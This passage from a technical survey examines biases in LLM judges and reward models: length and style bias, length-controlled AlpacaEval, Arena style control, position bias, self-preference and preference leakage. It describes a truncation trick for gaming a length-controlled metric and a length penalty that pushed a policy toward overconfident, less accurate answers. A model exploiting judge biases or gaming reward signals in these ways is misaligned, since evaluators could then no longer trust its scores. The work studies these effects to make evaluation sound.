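Rewarding length alone reproduced most or all of the win-rate gain, so a win over the SFT model was weak evidence that training with these reward models had improved the policy beyond what rewarding length could.

As the last column shows, the longest of eight SFT responses on WebGPT and RLCD was longer on average than a response from the length-trained policy, yet it won far less often. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on those two datasets dropped to 53 and 51 per cent. The bucket method also counts some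 real improvements as length. Policy X's warning about the heating would move its answer into a longer bucket, and the reward for the warning would then look like a reward for length.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated a mild pattern in their training data. The preferred response was the longer one in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the reward models scored the longer response higher in the vast majority of the pairs on which they were most confident, including those they got wrong.

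### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models still tend to score longer responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A further correction raised the highest correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at increasing scale, found that length mattered more than markdown in subjective evaluations. With more training, the gap between scores with and without style control widened on subjective tests but held steady or narrowed on other tests.

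Better answers may be longer, so a correlation with length is not itself a bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in several languages, more usefully compares judges' preference for longer responses with that of humans. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than humans did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. The average difference was 4.7 points, or 6.5 without three low-validity judges. An evaluator therefore can't assume the size or even the direction of a judge's length bias.

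When questions have a correct answer, an evaluator can measure length bias without human votes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right from its accuracy on pairs where the longer one is right. A judge with 60 per cent accuracy on the first set and 85 per cent on the second would have a length bias of 25 points.

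People also respond to length and formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. After adjustment for the model and other measured features of the text, answers that were one standard deviation longer had 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning. The increase was 45 per cent among answers shorter than the median and 6 per cent among longer ones. Extra length may help mostly when an answer is still missing something, although the data can't confirm that explanation.

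Bold text was associated with 11.0 per cent higher odds of winning. The association was much stronger when visitors voted after one exchange (15.8 per cent) than after several (3.1 per cent). Visitors chose whether to continue, so the difference doesn't prove that reading more makes people care less about bold text. Formatting can also mislead reward models, as the experiments on unsupported reward showed.

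### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's raw win rate was easy to manipulate through length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64 per cent. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 23 per cent. Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long.

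The calculation starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on prompt x:

P(policy wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term, θ, measures how much the judge favours the policy over the baseline in general. The length term is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the policy's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the regression's weight on length. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from another hundred tokens. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others.

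The second step is to set the length term to zero on every prompt, recompute the probabilities and average them.

Suppose θ is −0.2 and φ is 0.6. On two prompts, the policy's answer is longer by one standard deviation, so the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46. The prompt term is +0.5 on one prompt and −0.5 on the other.

| | Sum of terms, easier prompt | Sum of terms, harder prompt | Average win probability |
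|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | 0.76 | −0.24 | 56% |
| Length term set to zero | 0.30 | −0.70 | 45% |

The policy was ahead of the baseline and is now behind it. Unlike a win rate divided by length, the adjusted figure keeps the useful properties of a win rate: it stays between 0 and 100 per cent, a model scores 50 per cent against itself, and swapping the two models turns 45 per cent into 55 per cent.

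Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and the policy's sensitivity to difficulty separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change old results. They also slightly restrict the size of φ to make the metric harder to game. Without this restriction, someone could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. GPT-4's answers, cut this way, had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9 per cent. The restriction on φ reduced the latter to 12.2 per cent, which was still above the raw rate.

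On ordinary answers, the adjustment greatly reduced the effect of verbosity on win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted win rate was 42 per cent with the concise prompt and 52 per cent with the detailed one. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places. A preference-tuned Mistral model with answers 28 per cent longer than the baseline's fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is the main evidence that the adjustment brings the judge's verdicts closer to people's, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.07 in a bootstrap test).

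The estimate is fragile for a policy that always writes more than the baseline. The regression can measure how length affects verdicts on a model only if that model gives both long and short answers. Without short answers, the result at equal length is an extrapolation that depends on the regression formula. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model's answers include both.

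### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings: length, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The predicted chance that A beats B becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k)

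where β is a model's strength, z_k is the difference between the answers on feature k, and γ_k is the weight of that feature. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total before standardising it. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) and very little between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). All models share the same weights, so a model that always writes long answers gets an adjustment based largely on votes about other models.

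Length had a weight of 0.249, which implies that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models. The three markdown features had weights of 0.019 to 0.031. After controlling for all four features, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th place, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

These weights don't carry over to other settings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison with 795 votes, list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger weights than length (0.17). Long answers also tend to contain more markdown, so the regression divides a shared effect among the features, and the division can change with the voters, the models and the features included.

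The site, now called Arena, has since changed what it adjusts for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the Search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for votes collected inside its one-to-one chats, one to correct for position bias and the other for an advantage that models gained when the same organisation's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

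### When length is part of the improvement

The main objection to these regressions is that they can remove real quality along with bias, because length is an effect of the training under evaluation. If a policy learned to include a step it used to omit, its answers got longer because they improved, and an estimate at equal length leaves out some of that improvement.

Suppose policies X and Y each give the same answers as the SFT model on half of the prompts and longer answers on the other half, where the judge prefers the longer answer 80 per cent of the time. Both policies have a raw win rate of 65 per cent. Without the prompt term and the restriction on φ, the regression gives each policy a 50 per cent win rate at equal length, which is its length-controlled win rate.

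| Policy | What the longer answers add | Raw judged win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a needed step | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Y | repetition | 65% | 50% | 50% |

The adjustment gives the correct result for Y but removes a real 15-point gain for X. The two policies have identical lengths and verdicts, so no regression on those alone could give the correct result for both.

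Length control improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, which supports the claim that the AlpacaEval judge gave length too much weight. But this doesn't show that length should have no weight, because Arena voters also preferred longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared human rankings with seven capability benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven, though every confidence interval for the change included zero. Style adjustments can still change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. Many readers would find the new position more plausible, but that impression comes from their existing beliefs about the model.

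Another reply is that the adjusted win rate legitimately measures something different, which is how policies compare at a given length. A developer whose users read on small screens may want to know this. Adjusting for length also reduces the score gained by simply asking the model for more words. These are good reasons to publish an adjusted win rate beside the raw one, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend for rankings, but weaker reasons to publish it alone.

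An evaluator who has human votes on the same pairs can remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds the human one. In the earlier example, the judge's length term was 0.46. If a regression on the human votes gave 0.20, setting the length term to that value instead of zero would produce a win rate of 50 per cent, between the raw 56 and the length-controlled 45. This assumes that people and the judge differ only in the weight they give to length.

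A direct experiment would need fewer assumptions. LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both acknowledge that they cannot separate style from quality with their data, and Zilinskas and colleagues call for tests that vary the presentation while holding the content fixed. This is easy for formatting, because a short script can strip the bold text and headings from a policy's answers, and both people and the judge can then compare the two versions. Length is harder, because an editor has to cut repetition without cutting information.

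### Matching, reporting and penalising length

Evaluators can also compare only pairs of similar length. This avoids having to model the effect of length, but the prompts it discards are not a random sample. For policy X, it would discard exactly the prompts on which training had added the needed step. Matching may also leave very little data. For example, after PPO more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers, few of them were as short as the SFT model's.

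A length-balanced win rate keeps more of the data. It averages two win rates, one for prompts where the policy's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. Dubois and colleagues compared it with length control and with a length-normalised rate, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by the truncation trick |
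|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing did badly against the truncation trick because a few answers can determine one of the two averages. Length control had the highest correlation and the least variation, but all four correlations are high and the test covered only one benchmark of fairly simple English prompts.

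Whichever measure evaluators choose, they should also report both models' median response lengths and the win rate separately for prompts where the policy's answer was longer, similar in length or shorter. Suppose a policy wins 62 per cent of the time overall but only 51 per cent where the lengths are similar. Readers would then know to inspect the longer answers to see whether they contain needed steps or padding, which can't be determined from the figures alone.

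Developers can instead penalise length during training, which changes the policy but not the judge's bias. Early attempts were unreliable. Singhal and colleagues found that a length penalty prevented the reward from rising on two of their three datasets. On the third, it shortened responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. They also balanced the preference data so that the preferred response was longer about as often as it was shorter. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and won 57 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, it left the reward model with an accuracy of 53 per cent, barely better than guessing.

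QGLAS, a more recent method from *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), came closer to keeping quality while controlling length. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with QGLAS scored 20.4 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. Its length-adjusted score was 17.3, compared with 16.6 for training on quality alone and 14.1 and 16.9 for two rival length-control methods. Most of these differences are small, but the 3-point drop after adjustment shows why even a policy trained to control its length needs a length-adjusted score.

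A length penalty can also make other aspects of a model's responses worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token. Responses got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when developers remove one feature from a reward, training puts more pressure on others that correlate with it, such as a confident tone. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even one that includes the true rewards. Developers who penalise length therefore need to sample fresh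 responses from the trained policy and check their correctness, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) as well as their length.

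## Judges that favour a position, their own outputs or related models

A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first in the prompt, or because it comes second. Length bias does not depend on where the answer appears.

### Measured position bias

Researchers measure position bias by net lean and flip rate. Net lean is how far the win rate of the answer shown first lies from 50 per cent when the judge compares every pair in both orders. Flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer when the order is reversed. A judge can have a flip rate of 40 per cent and no net lean if half its flips favour the answer shown first and half favour the answer shown second.

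*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the net lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench. The lean was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The last two had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so repeating their evaluations would not have exposed the lean.

A judge's lean towards the first or second answer can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary there, yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers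 that contain advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear lean. Evaluators therefore need to measure the lean on their own prompts.

Flip rates can be high for small judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 76 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found an average of 55 per cent across judges from four open-weight families, with Gemma 2 at 79 per cent.

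Random noise cannot explain a flip rate above 50 per cent. If a judge picks the policy's answer with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 per cent.

Position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Developers face this situation when they compare neighbouring checkpoints of one policy.

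### Judging each pair in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the answers for the second run, and average the two results. Suppose a developer does this to compare a policy with its SFT baseline on four prompts.

| Prompt | Winner with policy first | Winner with policy second | Average score for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | policy | policy | 1 |
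| 2 | baseline | baseline | 0 |
| 3 | policy | baseline | 0.5 |
| 4 | policy | tie | 0.75 |

On prompt 3, the verdict changes with the order of the answers because the judge picks whichever comes first. The policy's win rate would be 75 per cent if its answer always came first and 37.5 per cent if it always came second. The average over both orders is 56 per cent.

Some evaluators, including Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, let a clear verdict override a tie, which would give the policy a full win on prompt 4 and raise its win rate to 62.5 per cent. Evaluators should report which rule they use. Under either rule, the two verdicts count as one prompt in the confidence interval calculation.

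To see what swapping removes, let q be the log-odds with which the judge would prefer the policy's answer if position had no effect, and let b be a constant bonus for the first slot. The policy's chances of winning are then

policy first: sigmoid(q + b)

policy second: sigmoid(q − b)

If the judge rates the answers equally, q is 0 and the two chances average exactly 50 per cent, whatever the size of b. But if q is 1 and b is 2, the chances are 95 and 27 per cent, with an average of 61 per cent. Without the position bonus, the judge would prefer the policy's answer 73 per cent of the time, so swapping makes the comparison fair but also shrinks the policy's lead.

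The Gemma judge flips its verdict on 79 per cent of pairs, and these all become ties, so even a perfect policy could not score above 61 per cent. Replacing such a judge is better than averaging its verdicts.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a bias tied to content. If the judge adds a bonus c to an answer with bullet points, that answer's chances of winning in the two orders become sigmoid(q + c + b) and sigmoid(q + c − b), and c remains in the average. A judge could pick the bulleted answer in both orders every time and appear perfectly consistent.

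### Self-preference and deserved preference

Self-preference is another bias tied to content, in which a judge favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. A high win rate for its own answers does not prove self-preference, because those answers may be better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference by subtracting the win rate a panel of three other models gives the judge's answers from the win rate the judge gives them itself. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B on 52.3 per cent of prompts, but the panel preferred them on 54.5 per cent, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Llama gave Qwen 50.0 per cent on the same answers, so comparing only the two models' judgements would suggest that Qwen favoured itself. Against the same opponent, the difference between judge and panel was 41.7 percentage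 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

This method depends on the panel's accuracy. In a check on 100 prompts, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66 per cent and human annotators gave it 63 per cent, though the two agreed on only 74 of the prompts. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores directly, in a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and separate bonuses for the judge's own answers and those of other models in its family.

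When questions have verifiable answers, researchers can measure a judge's bias towards its own answers without a panel or annotators. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual knowledge and code, using cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97 per cent of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can hold because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

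The 86 per cent looks like strong evidence of bias, but a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer on the other side stayed the same. They define self-preference as

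P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62 per cent and other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent, a self-preference of 19 points after subtracting the second figure from the first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 35.5 per cent to 0.3 points. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, confusion about hard questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods.

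The remaining bias was uneven across models and still clear in several large Qwen models. The control is also weaker on open-ended tasks, where two answers can both lose to a third and still differ in quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the new control, reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased the bias of some Qwen judges.

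Precise grading criteria do not remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a unit test. They divided the rate at which each judge passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed unrelated models' failed answers. On the code benchmark, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 also gave the correct verdict 97 per cent of the time, so its ratio probably compares two low error rates. On the instruction-following benchmark, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. Self-preference was most severe when judges compared two answers, the format used to calculate win rates.

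### Families and familiar text

Judges also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues measured this without letting any judge assess its own generations. They kept the family under evaluation fixed and changed the judge:

family bonus = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 per cent support and the other three judges gave them 54.4 per cent, a bonus of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families gives 16 points, but that figure also reflects the quality of Qwen's answers, which were the strongest in the set. The same comparison makes the Yi judge look unbiased, although its bonus was also 7.6 points. The average bonus over four families was 6.7 points. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect, but the two annotators agreed on only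 266 of 400 pairs, so they could have missed some differences in quality.

One proposed cause is familiarity. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, measures how surprising a text is to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and that models tend to assign low perplexity to their own answers. Awuni and colleagues found that answers had a perplexity of about 2 for a judge from the same family and about 4 for other judges. Accounting for this difference in their regression reduced the family effect by 61 per cent, but a significant effect remained. They do not claim that familiarity caused that 61 per cent.

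*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers evidence against familiarity as the main cause of self-preference. Judges changed their scores for identical text when a label attributed it to themselves or to another model, which perplexity cannot explain. Without labels, self-preference was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for quality and judge severity. Most evaluations hide the author, however, so familiarity could still matter there. Keeping model names out of the judge's prompt is an easy precaution against label bias.

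### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the title phrase for the inflated scores that result when the model that generated the training data is related to the judge. They distinguish three relationships:

- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
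- Both belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained "student" model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The average of the two judges' win rates for that student is A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)]/2, and the leakage score is

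½ × {[W(i, i) − A(i, j)]/A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)]/A(j, i)}

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 per cent, while Gemini gave that student 36.8 per cent. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 per cent above the two judges' average of 45.95. Gemini gave its own student 63.2 per cent and GPT-4o gave it 44.9, so Gemini's figure is 16.9 per cent above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4 per cent. When win rates are near 50 per cent, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points, which here is 18.3.

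| Student | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

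GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are the exception, with scores close to zero. When the team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its scores averaged between 10 and 15 per cent with GPT-4o or Gemini, but −3.5 and 0.9 per cent with Llama.

A score of zero means that the two judges gave the same win rates, which would also happen if both overrated the same student by the same amount. A high score does not show which judge is biased. To find out, the team had three annotators compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' choices, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

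The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6 per cent across the two benchmarks when the generator was also the judge. When those students generated data for new students and the original models judged the results, the score was still 19.3 or 22.3 per cent, depending on whether the prompts were reused. With judges from the same family as the generator, it was 8.9 per cent for close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, and 2.8 per cent for more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

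Leakage also rose with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no clear safe level. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time, so the answers carried traces of their source. Rewriting answers to neutralise their style reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. But in a separate test on human-labelled pairs, neither paraphrasing nor telling the judge to be impartial reduced its excess errors in favour of related models.

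### When one family labels and judges

Leakage can also arise when the model that labelled the preference pairs judges the tuned policy. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data and sampled two responses per prompt from it. They had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the pairs, then trained a separate policy on each set of labels with DPO. The leakage score was 7.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. These scores are much lower than when models learned to imitate the generators' text, because labels pass on less of a model's style than whole answers do.

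An average score of about 5 per cent still matters, because a policy with a 54 per cent win rate from a related judge might get 49 per cent from an unrelated one. The gap could be smaller against an SFT baseline, because both policies in the experiment had learned from a judge. It could be larger after heavier training, which tends to amplify the labeller's errors.

Developers can describe a judge's independence by what it shares with the training signal:

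| Relation of judge to training signal | Errors they are likely to share |
|---|---|
| Same model | Nearly all systematic errors |
| Same data, or one trained on the other's outputs | Errors in the labels and habits of style |
| Same family | Errors from common pretraining and a taste for familiar text |
| No known relation | Widespread biases, such as one towards length |
| Human raters | Errors that the labels copied from people |

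Inheritance produced much more leakage than family membership in these experiments, and the reward models discussed earlier favoured policies from their own family only slightly. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so a judge and policy with no known relation may still be linked by inheritance. A developer who used GPT-4o to label pairs should at least judge the policy with a model from another company, and name both models.

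### Panels of judges

Combining several judges by majority vote works well if their errors are independent. If three independent judges are each right on 80 per cent of pairs, their majority vote is right on about 90 per cent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still right on only 80 per cent.

Real panels fall between these cases. Suppose all the judges are wrong on the same 10 per cent of pairs, perhaps because the worse answer looks more thorough, and err independently on the rest. If each judge is right on 80 per cent of all pairs, a panel of three is right on 87 per cent. Adding judges brings the figure closer to 90 per cent but never above it. If the shared errors all favour the policy, they add 10 points to its win rate however many judges vote. The judges would also be unanimous on those pairs, so a high rate of agreement would not show that the panel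 is accurate.

Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges helped most, and mixing families helped less. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the composition of a panel balanced across their four families altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes. Leaving out any judge related to the policy or to its labels removes one known source of bias.

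Adding more judges or swapping the order of the answers does not correct a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Judges can also share errors about correctness. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found that many commercial and open judges of the time often preferred a wrong answer in an appealing style to a correct one. Outputs that did not answer the prompt have also received high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

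## Human preference as the standard, and where it fails

To find errors that all automatic judges share, evaluators need a standard outside the judges, and for open-ended prompts they usually choose human preference. Most people can say which of two replies they would rather receive if they were panicking about a presentation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such feedback is much easier to give than a demonstration, and that the people giving it need not be good at the task. Someone who can't write a good speech can still choose between two, but they may choose the one with a false statistic because they can state a preference without checking the facts.

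### How often people agree

Even one person's preference can change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

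This inconsistency limits how well any judge can match people. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite from a pair 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their choices on that pair then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A judge that always named the usual favourite would match only 80 per cent of the person's individual choices.

People also disagree with each other. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, the MT-Bench labelers, mostly graduate students, agreed with each other on 81 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with a labeler on 85 per cent. With ties included, the figures fell to 63 and 66 per cent. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones.

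GPT-4's lead over the labelers doesn't mean it judged better. By the same calculation as before, people who agree with each other 81 per cent of the time each side with the majority on about 89 per cent of pairs, so a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with a labeler about 89 per cent of the time. GPT-4 fell short of that, and its mistakes may have been consistent, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel when averaged. When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The labelers called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or its explanation may just have been persuasive.

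Published datasets can make people look more consistent than they are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators judge each pair of responses, kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering is sensible for training data, but an evaluator who tests a judge on the remaining pairs will overestimate how well it does on unfiltered ones.

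### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. If ties are a third equally common verdict, chance agreement is 33 per cent, and GPT-4's 66 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

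Agreement rates in recent papers depend heavily on what people are judging. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, compares overall preferences on 300 pairs of responses. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, people judge whether a response contains a particular violation, and in *BLUEX v2* (2026) they judge whether an answer to a Brazilian university entrance exam meets a marking criterion.

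| Study | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP*, preference | nearly 80% | up to 90% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, violation | 89% (κ = 0.76) | 87% (κ = 0.71) |
| *BLUEX v2*, exam criterion | 94.5% (κ = 0.82) | 87–89.5% (κ = 0.64–0.69) |

People agreed more about specific criteria than about which response they preferred. The exam judge most often erred by passing answers that the human markers had failed. In the preference study, language models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. This agreement could reflect accuracy or shared preferences.

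Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, which matters when a policy is much better than its baseline. Suppose people prefer the policy on 90 per cent of pairs and a useless judge picks it every time, giving it a win rate of 100 per cent. The judge agrees with people on 90 per cent of pairs, but chance agreement is also 90 per cent, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can also be low because nearly every item received the same verdict. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checking annotations agreed 92.6 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything correct. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators accepted all 400 items on one question, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). When they had to select every acceptable reply in the same 400 situations, their selections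 matched exactly in only 62 per cent. Evaluators should therefore publish how often each rater gave each verdict, along with percentage agreement and kappa.

A judge that always grades one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same grade, so numerical grades need a test of agreement as well as correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore adds a second test, which places the judge in a group with three people and measures how many standard deviations its average kappa lies from the human average. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. If their kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge at 0.78 is almost 2.5 standard deviations below the average, although the difference hardly matters in practice.

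### From single pairs to rankings

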